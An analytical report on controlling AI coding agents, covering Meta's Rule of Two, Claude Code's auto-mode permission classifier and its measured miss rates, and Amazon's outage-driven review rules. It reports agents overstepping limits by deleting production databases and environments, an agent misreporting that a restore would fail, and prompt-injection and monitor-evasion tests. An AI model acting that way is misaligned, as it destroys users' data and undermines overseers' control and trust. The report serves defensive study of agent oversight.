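The rule would probably have allowed the PocketOS agent to run unsupervised, since planted text apparently played no part in its mistake. Meta's examples of acceptable designs include a similar internal coding agent, which can change some production systems with as little human involvement as possible, provided that it reads only material from trusted authors. This restriction protects the agent from outsiders but doesn't prevent its own errors.

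Meta says that following the rule is not enough to protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that the rule supplements the older principle of giving software only the access it needs. Meta has since had such a failure. Axios reported in March 2026 that one of Meta's in-house agents posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and this gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta found no evidence that anyone had looked at the information, and the report gives no indication of a prompt injection.

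The rule is also based on what an agent can do, not on what its user has authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. An agent with permission to manage a shared repository can follow the Rule of Two and still delete a colleague's branches.

### Whether two properties are safe

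Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent which reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Adding an exception for that pair would fix the problem but complicate the rule.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the category of sensitive systems includes any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without access to such systems could change things only in a sandbox or another environment isolated from production. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

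This answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Someone now has to decide which systems matter, which is the kind of severity judgement that factor scoring is meant to organise. A company might decide that its public test server does not matter, then discover that an attacker can use it to send spam. Meta lists the spread of spam among the problems the rule does not solve.

Other pairs also leave some risk. An agent that reads untrusted reports and private code but can only write drafts might recommend a malicious package to an engineer, who then installs it. Meta acknowledges that an agent compromised by prompt injection can still give its user false information.

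### Jobs that need all three properties

People like OpenClaw because it combines the three properties. An assistant that can read any email, look up the relevant files and send a reply is more useful than one that can do only two of these things. Meta expects some popular uses to be hard to fit into the rule, especially background jobs where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that users may confirm requests without reading them, so an agent can formally satisfy the rule without any real supervision.

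Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest property to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting the network requests ChatGPT can make. It does not stop planted instructions from reaching the model or affecting its answers. OpenAI's head of security recommended it only for people at high risk, because it disables some useful functions.

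Meta is also researching whether other AI systems could supervise agents. In August Anthropic published a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with automated checks on their actions. If this result holds up in ordinary use, many coding agents could have all three properties without a person approving each step. But even if the attempts were independent, no successes in 720 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and attackers can choose which weaknesses to target.

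Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that any such check could catch an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests, and the downloading program steals data. Many legitimate projects give similar instructions. Willison still preferred to run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm. Limiting access this way seems the better choice for now on a machine that holds customers' data, because the protection does not depend on recognising the attack.

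### Unapproved use after a ban

A ban may lead employees to use a tool secretly. Forrester's analyst argued that users always find ways to make their work easier, which is a plausible opinion but not a measurement. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reported that use kept growing despite the warnings, but that growth could have come entirely from people using it at home or at companies that allowed it. There do not seem to be sound figures on how many employees kept using OpenClaw after their employer banned it.

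The details of a ban probably affect how much use stays hidden. CloudOne Digital told anyone who had already tried the agent to disconnect it and notify the security team, which would help replace passwords and tokens and check the device. The Meta executive's team heard that they could lose their jobs. That threat would give an employee who had already connected OpenClaw to a work account good reason to hide it, while CloudOne Digital's offer of help would give them good reason to report it. Unreported use is dangerous because a stolen token can keep working until someone cancels it.

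Technical blocks help only on equipment the company controls. Cisco's software, for example, can block OpenClaw's website on managed devices, but it cannot stop someone from photographing a document and giving it to an agent at home. An approved place to experiment, like the ones at Valere and Cisco, gives curious employees less reason to do that. It also lets the company learn what employees want to use the agent for.

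### Whether companies eased the bans

OpenClaw's developers have since addressed some of the objections. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that the version released at the end of August had stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls and better records of the agent's actions. Public interest had fallen considerably since its peak in March.

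These changes had not persuaded most companies by the autumn. In September, Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, on OpenClaw's own blog, that IT departments in most organisations still banned such agents by default. Lin was announcing a version designed to overcome that resistance and based the claim on feedback from organisations, not a survey. None of the companies that banned OpenClaw in January and February seems to have announced a change of policy, although they could have relaxed their rules privately. Valere's 60 days would have ended in early April, and it does not appear to have published the outcome.

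Red Hat and OpenAI were already testing the new version internally. OpenAI has reason to favor it, since it hired Steinberger and began the enterprise project before donating it to the OpenClaw Foundation. OpenAI's agents have full access to codebases, and an employee described one that investigates faults reported in chat, writes a fix and merges it into the shared code. That agent can clearly reach and change sensitive systems, so the Rule of Two requires supervision if it also reads untrusted text. Messages from colleagues may be trustworthy enough, but the agent also reads logs, and software logs often contain text that outsiders typed.

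## Claude Code's auto mode: deciding action by action

An agent with all three of the properties in Meta's Rule of Two still spends most of its time on harmless actions. Asking a person to approve every action wastes their attention, but asking about none leaves the few harmful ones unchecked. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model, a classifier, to decide whether to approve an action based on what it would do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for one type of business customer (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). It is now the default mode for terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

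### Why people approve almost everything

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs most commands. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August it put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are for harmless commands. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks but 3% of its requests about single actions, and that many turn the requests off. By June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of those rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

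Research from outside the company suggests the same. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code does not make up for this, since a deleted file or a leaked password may leave no trace in it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review. Awareness of the danger therefore does not seem to be enough to make developers check carefully, though people who use agents heavily may also hear about more incidents.

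User review also fails for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when they were short of time.

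### Which actions the classifier reviews

Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter. It suspends broad rules because they would exempt the commands that could do the most damage.

Edits to files inside the project also go ahead without review. Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect them later in the project's saved history. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the launch of any helper agent.

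The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives only a one-word verdict, which is fast and uses little compute. If it flags the action, it goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage is meant to allow harmless actions that the first wrongly flagged.

In the March design, the classifier read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removed the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages, because prompt injections arrive through them. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to hijack the agent.

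This protection also prevents the classifier from checking the agent's actions against tool results. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to resist prompt injection, and says the classifier rarely needs the results anyway.

### The block rules and the user's consent

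At launch the classifier had more than twenty default block rules, in four groups:

- destroying or leaking data, for example by overwriting a project's shared history or sending internal files to an outside service;
- weakening security, for example by disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions;
- trusting things without good reason, for example by running code from an unknown source or searching for usable credentials;
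- bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by deploying to production or changing shared resources that the agent did not create.

The PocketOS deletion would have fallen under at least two of these groups, since the agent used a token it had come across and permanently destroyed data. PocketOS was not using auto mode, and even a matching rule might not have blocked the deletion.

After finding a matching rule, the classifier checks for exceptions, such as installing a package that the project already lists. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. A question like "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction.

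In the current version, Anthropic separates hard rules from soft ones. Users cannot override a hard rule, and the built-in hard rule covers sending data to outsiders. An exception or an explicit request can override a soft rule, but the request has to describe the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the shared history with a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. That approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs new approval.

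The request to "clean up old branches" led the agent to write a command deleting every matching branch on the shared server. The classifier's first stage should flag this as destructive. The second stage classifies the deletion as irreversible, possibly affecting colleagues, and not covered by any exception. The user asked for a clean-up but never mentioned the server, so the classifier blocks the command.

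The session continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the decision. Here it could delete the local copies or ask the user which branches to remove. If the user replies with the names of two branches on the server, the reply counts for the classifier as specific consent to delete those two.

After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the March design, it ended unattended runs at that point because there was nobody to ask. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This is convenient for long jobs, but it weakens the protection against an agent that keeps trying after being blocked while nobody is watching.

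### The first results

Before launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage cut this false-block rate to 0.4%. After a false block, the agent can try another route, so it usually needs one more attempt.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6%, so the second stage's reasoning, which clears harmless actions the first stage flags, also lets more harmful ones through. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

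In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to force-push. In other cases, it relied on the user's approval of something similar earlier in the session. Adding more dangerous commands to the list would not prevent such errors. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

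Anthropic called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement over running the agent with no checks, but arguably worse than carefully reading every request. Auto mode's overall benefit therefore depends on how many people actually read the requests carefully.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published an answer in August, based on a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment. They knew it was a coding study but were not told which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running anything dangerous.

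The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so having an equally inattentive person review the commands the classifier allowed would have helped very little.

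Human testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the human decline may be because testers who approve quickly get through more requests, so they make up a larger share of those still being counted late in a session.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers, who were paid to complete an exercise and had nothing to lose, were also probably less careful than people working on their own company's database would be. But those people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier, so the conclusion that auto mode beats habitual clicking looks fairly safe. Willison, who was sceptical of the company's claims about prompt injection, accepted this part of the argument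 but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

The larger limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous. The classifier is known to be weak at judging whether a vague request covers a plausible action, and inserting a dangerous command into an unrelated task hardly tests that.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. It scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the graded sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

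This comparison uses people's real work, but it is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm. The flagged sessions were not a random sample, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary sessions go wrong. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will be lower in auto mode even if it is no safer. Users also choose their own mode, and those who work on production systems may prefer manual approval because their work is riskier.

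Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a test that was less likely to overstate the classifier's performance. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

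Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice makes sense as long as something else handles the routine requests, which auto mode can do. Anthropic's own study found that people miss 86% of dangerous commands, but a person asked to approve one database migration a week is in a very different position from a tester facing the fifty-first request of the day.

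### When the request leaves out the limits

Independent researchers have reported much higher miss rates. The first such test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with the scope or the risk deliberately left unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far. More than a third of all the actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

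Ji and colleagues attributed the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to a fundamentally different workload. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated that difference. They gave the same 128 tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, all of which have automatic permission checkers. An answer key specified which jobs, files or branches each task allowed the agent to touch. On the original requests, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions outside this scope.

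In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a certain range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

This was the usual pattern. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to a named user and a named project. They resubmitted the same actions to the same checkers:

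| Checker | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together because the checkers had information they had previously lacked. The exact figures for Claude Code are uncertain, since they rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions. When Yang and colleagues ran its checker on the original requests three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the 24. With the limits stated, it missed two, far below that range.

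Replacing the model in Claude Code's checker with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, reduced the misses from ten to one. This happened only because Opus 5.5 refused to give any second-stage verdict, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Anthropic's lower error rates came from different kinds of cases. An employee or a later reviewer had recognised each of its 52 overeager actions as wrong, whereas most of the out-of-scope actions in the later test were wrong only under a rule that nobody had given the checker. Its 10,000 ordinary calls were everyday work, while the authorised actions in the operations tasks were deletions, restarts and cancellations that look much like harmful ones. The classifier therefore has no single true miss rate. Yang and colleagues sensibly recommend that anyone reporting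 a miss rate also report how they decided which actions were harmful and what information the checker had.

Missing information does not account for all the misses. Under Anthropic's own principle, whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised, so a vague request should have led to more blocks. Anthropic's classifier tended to identify the danger but misjudge whether the user had authorised the action. Codex had a different problem. Even when the limits were stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions that it rated as medium-risk with little authorisation, mostly because it judged their effects to be small or reversible.

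Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. When Qu and colleagues removed statements of consent, the rate of overeager actions rose by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model they compared across products.

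Without such limits, agents tend to guess. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied how clearly 69 operations tasks specified the action, the target and the possible damage. When the agents acted, they crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs. They were barely more hesitant when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system.

The improvement Yang and colleagues measured is probably a best case, because they took the extra sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A real user will forget some limits, and nobody has measured how much work it takes to write them down and keep them up to date.

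### What a command does not reveal

Even a complete rule may be impossible to apply from the text of a command alone. For example, a rule may let the agent cancel only the user's own jobs, but a command to cancel job 4817 doesn't show whose job it is. Yang and colleagues tested this with a common checking procedure and nine models. With the limits stated, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations when the results of earlier tool calls were removed, compared with 4% when they were included.

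For this kind of work, the classifier seems to need tool results more often than Anthropic thinks. But restoring them would bring back text that an attacker may have written, and the classifier did worse on Anthropic's overeager actions when it received both the results and the agent's explanations. Claude Code now supplies a few selected facts instead. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether the project has any and passes the result to the classifier.

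The effect of a command can also depend on files that the classifier has not read. The common command `make clean && make` follows instructions in a project file, so it could delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox first. A model then reads a short report of what changed and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

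On 682 tasks that could each lead to a specific harm, the agent caused that harm in 19.7% of runs with no approval, 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% when Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code. On 102 tasks in which a routine-looking tool also destroyed a file, harm occurred in 62.7% of runs with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. The classifier ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so these results do not measure the product as customers use it. The researchers were also testing their own system, partly on tasks they had designed. But both approaches used the same model, so the difference suggests that observing effects is valuable.

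A trial run works best for commands that act on local files. It can't safely test a command that acts on a remote database, because restoring the sandbox would not restore the database. Caper therefore cuts off the network during the trial and reports any attempted connection.

Anthropic has also chosen to interrupt rarely, even though this means allowing more than a task needs. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode and four research systems on many calls that a task did not require. Weighted by the harm they could do, auto mode allowed 30% of these calls, while the research systems allowed 8% to 13%. But auto mode refused at most 2.5% of the calls that the task was entitled to make, while the research systems refused 5% to 40% of them. The comparison is imperfect because Sharma and colleagues could test auto mode only on the calls that its agent agreed to propose.

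All these tests concern single actions. Harm that builds up over many acceptable-looking steps is the reason OpenAI reviews whole trajectories.

### Where an organisation can set its own limits

A company that uses Claude Code can write down many of the limits its employees would otherwise leave unstated. The agent and the classifier now both read a project's instruction file, so a line such as "never force push" guides both. Administrators can also list the company's trusted code repositories, storage and internal websites. By default, the classifier treats only the current project and the servers already connected to it as trusted, and it treats any system with "prod" in its name as sensitive.

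Some of these instructions are firmer than others. If a user tells the agent "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit, but the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. An organisation's soft block rules last longer, but a developer can override them by adding a personal exception. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule set by an administrator, which applies before the classifier runs and which neither the user nor the classifier can override.

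The defaults can also change. In March, auto mode blocked agents from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the team's shared version. Anthropic now allows this by default, although the classifier still checks the content of the push and treats branches with names like "production" separately. A company that wants a colleague to see each change before it reaches the main branch has to add a rule requiring approval or enforce this on the server that hosts the code.

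## Amazon's outages: risk judged by the system being changed

In March 2026 Amazon reportedly told its engineers that, for 90 days, any change to about 335 critical retail systems would need two reviewers, whether a person or AI had written the code. Other reports described a rule requiring extra approval for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies having introduced. The reports followed a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site. News coverage often combines those outages with an earlier one in Amazon's cloud business, AWS, but the two episodes had different causes.

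### The Kiro outage of December 2025

In mid-December a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention.

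Amazon published a correction the next day, blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that an engineer or program takes on for a job. Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage, databases or AI services, and led to no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

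AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its correction, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". With a narrower role, the deletion would have failed, so Amazon is right that access controls were a cause. But the broad role does not explain why the agent reportedly chose to delete a whole environment to fix a fault. It is still unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion, or whether someone had switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation.

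Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for production access. Whether someone needs a review depends on the system they want to access, regardless of the tool they use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The figures for the two best-documented incidents come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon recorded about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, was reportedly one of the triggers. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after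 someone deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly meeting on 10 March. A document prepared for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that the reference to AI had been removed before the meeting. According to CNBC, Treadwell also wrote that best practices and safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

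Amazon responded with another public correction, which made these points:

- the outages reviewed at the meeting were separate and unrelated;
- only one of them involved AI tools in any way;
- in that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki;
- the cause was unrelated to AI, because Amazon's systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have;
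- none of the outages involved AI-written code;
- AWS was not involved;
- Amazon had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

Amazon added that it had fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance, and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

### What remains disputed

Amazon's correction and the leaked document may refer to different things. The correction covers a few outages from about a week, whereas the document described a trend that went back months. "AI-written code" is also narrower than "AI-assisted changes". An engineer who types a command on an AI tool's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. Amazon has not published a list of the earlier incidents, so it is not possible to tell from public evidence how much AI contributed to the longer trend.

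Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, described a reported plan to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that there was no such requirement. Some later commentary, such as Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, wrongly treats the rule as an established fact.

The evidence for the 90-day reset also comes from leaked documents, but Amazon's denial does not contradict it. Amazon denied having a new approval rule for engineers who use AI, which could be true even if it required more approvals from everyone who changes its checkout system. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* includes Amazon's rejection of the claim about senior approval, but no denial of the reset.

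### A rule for the tool or a rule for the target

The reported rules would select a change for review if AI helped to make it (a tool rule) or if it affects a system on a list (a target rule). Amazon's list consisted of the "Tier-1" systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments.

Under the reported reset, engineers changing a Tier-1 system had to record the change in an internal approval tool and get two people to review it. An automated system also checked changes against Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and described it as temporary. Amazon would meanwhile invest in longer-lasting safeguards, some using AI agents and others using rules that give the same answer every time.

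Some evidence supports a tool rule. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites a study of 470 proposed changes to open-source projects, in which AI-authored code had about 1.7 times as many issues as code written by people. CodeRabbit, which sells code review, ran the study, but the result is plausible. AI also lets engineers produce more changes than their colleagues can review carefully.

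A tool rule becomes less useful as more engineers use AI. Anthropic told Fortune in early 2026 that AI generated 70% to 90% of its code. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a week, 800 of them with AI, and that AI-assisted changes are 1.7 times as likely to contain a serious fault. The tool rule would send those 800 changes to review, and they would contain about 87% of the serious faults. On average, 800 changes picked at random would contain 80%.

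If 50 of the 1,000 changes affect critical systems and each of those gets two reviewers, the target rule requires only 100 reviews. Most faults go unreviewed, but they are in systems where a failure would do much less harm. Amazon says nobody inquired about the interruption to Cost Explorer, whereas one bad change to its shopping site reportedly caused it to lose millions of orders.

The target rule is also easier to enforce. Deployment software needs to be told where a change is going, so it can hold the change until two people have approved it. It usually can't reliably detect whether AI helped. Under a rule based on AI use, a company would have to decide whether to count accepting a suggested line, asking a chatbot to explain an error, or letting an agent write the whole change. It would then depend on engineers to report their AI use honestly, even though doing so could mean waiting for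 a busy colleague's approval.

Those colleagues are already under strain. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan also cites, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them. Requiring senior approval for every AI-assisted change by a junior engineer would give senior engineers even more work. Testers in Anthropic's study of auto mode also caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests, which is another reason to ask for review rarely.

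Wharton's article recommends combining the two rules by requiring senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. This would require fewer reviews than either rule alone. But it would exempt a dangerous change to the payment system if an engineer had written it without AI, and somebody would still have to find out who had used AI.

### What each rule misses

The table shows which of Amazon's own incidents each rule would have covered. "Covered" means only that the rule would have required a review, which might not have prevented the outage.

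| Incident | Tool rule | Target rule for critical retail systems |
|---|---|---|
| AWS database outage, October 2025 | Missed | Missed |
| Kiro outage, December 2025 | Covered | Missed |
| Bad advice from an outdated wiki, March 2026 | Depends on the definition of AI assistance | Probably covered |
| Unapproved production change, 5 March 2026 | Apparently missed | Covered |

The first incident was much larger than the Kiro outage. AWS said it was triggered by a hidden defect in the automated system that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. Customers in the Northern Virginia region had trouble connecting to DynamoDB for nearly three hours, and some new servers had connection problems until the following afternoon. A rule covering AI tools would not apply, because this was conventional automation. A list of critical cloud systems would presumably include DynamoDB, but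 two reviewers could easily have missed a defect that no one had noticed before.

The Kiro outage best shows why a list of critical retail systems is not enough on its own. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which would never have been on such a list. An organisation can accept this gap if the systems left out are minor, as Cost Explorer appears to have been. The gap is more serious when an unlisted system can damage a listed one. At Amazon, an outdated wiki helped cause a retail outage, and few companies would think to list internal documentation as a critical system.

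The 5 March outage was a different problem because someone deployed the change without going through Amazon's existing formal approval process. More reviewers would not have helped unless the deployment software also blocked unapproved changes. The automated checks may therefore have been the more important part of the reset, although it is unclear from the available reports whether engineers could bypass them.

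### Two deleted databases

The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025 is a useful test of the target rule outside a large company. Fortune reported at the time that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. A database that size would be insignificant to Amazon, so each organisation's list has to reflect which losses would seriously harm it, and for a small business the live customer database belongs at the top.

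A tool rule would have been almost useless to Lemkin. The agent was building the software, so the rule would have flagged nearly everything it did, from changing a button to deleting the database. The target rule distinguishes between those two actions.

Even so, Amazon's version of the rule would probably not have prevented the deletion. It requires people to review code changes before deployment, but Replit's agent could send a command directly to the database. Someone building software alone also has no colleagues to review changes. Lemkin's freeze was already a kind of target rule and covered the right system, but nothing enforced it.

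In early 2026, an engineer named Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. Instead of cleaning up duplicates, it erased the live site's network, services and database, which held years of course data. AWS support helped him recover the data. Grigorev later confirmed what had happened and admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes, which removed the safety checks that should have stopped the deletion.

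Grigorev's case shows that a target rule has to be enforced on the target system itself. An instruction to ask before changing the live system would probably have failed, because the automation had misidentified that system as a duplicate. A lock on the database would have worked regardless of how the agent had classified it.

### Separation, credentials and backups

Separating test systems from live ones would have helped Lemkin most, because the agent's command would then have destroyed only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database and that this should never be possible. Replit then began separating development from production automatically.

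Separation could have protected Grigorev too, but only if the laptop had no access to the live site during the clean-up. Different names or folders would not have been enough, because the setup mistake had already caused the automation to mix up the systems. Separation would also have done little to prevent the Kiro outage if the engineer had asked the agent to repair the live service, since some work has to be done on live systems.

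Narrower credentials would probably have prevented all three deletions. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to the engineer's role having too many permissions. An agent can often update a service with permission only to read and modify it, while permission to delete the whole environment stays with a separate role that a person must activate. This is less convenient when the job involves deleting something, and the protection is incomplete because an agent that can edit every record in a database can also overwrite them all with nonsense.

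Backups limit the damage from a deletion but don't prevent it. Lemkin recovered the data even though the agent had wrongly reported that a restore would not work. Grigorev had to rely on AWS support, which suggests that he had no independent copy ready to use. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. A backup is useful in such cases only if it is stored where the agent's credentials cannot delete it and someone has tested restoring it. Backups also cannot recover orders that customers were unable to place during an outage.

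These three protections work the same way whether the command comes from an AI agent, a tired engineer or an intruder with a stolen password. That makes them more useful than a control that applies only to AI, and they avoid arguments like the one over whether Kiro or its user was at fault. They do not help when the agent has a legitimate reason to change the live system but makes a bad change, which is when the two reviewers are most useful.

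### After the 90 days

If the reset began when the press reported it, it ended in June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have published the results, so it is unclear whether the extra reviews became permanent, how much they slowed engineers, or whether outages became rarer. Even a fall in outages would be hard to attribute to the second reviewer, because Amazon introduced documentation requirements and automated checks at the same time.

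Amazon has since changed some of its incentives for using AI. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), employees had reportedly been running agents on pointless tasks to climb Kirorank, an unofficial leaderboard that the company closed in May over concerns about computing costs. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to the company's software engineers published in October, recommends judging engineers by long-term outcomes and calls measures such as the amount of AI they use "deeply flawed". The memo also says that engineers who find that AI does not help with their work should document why and tell their manager.

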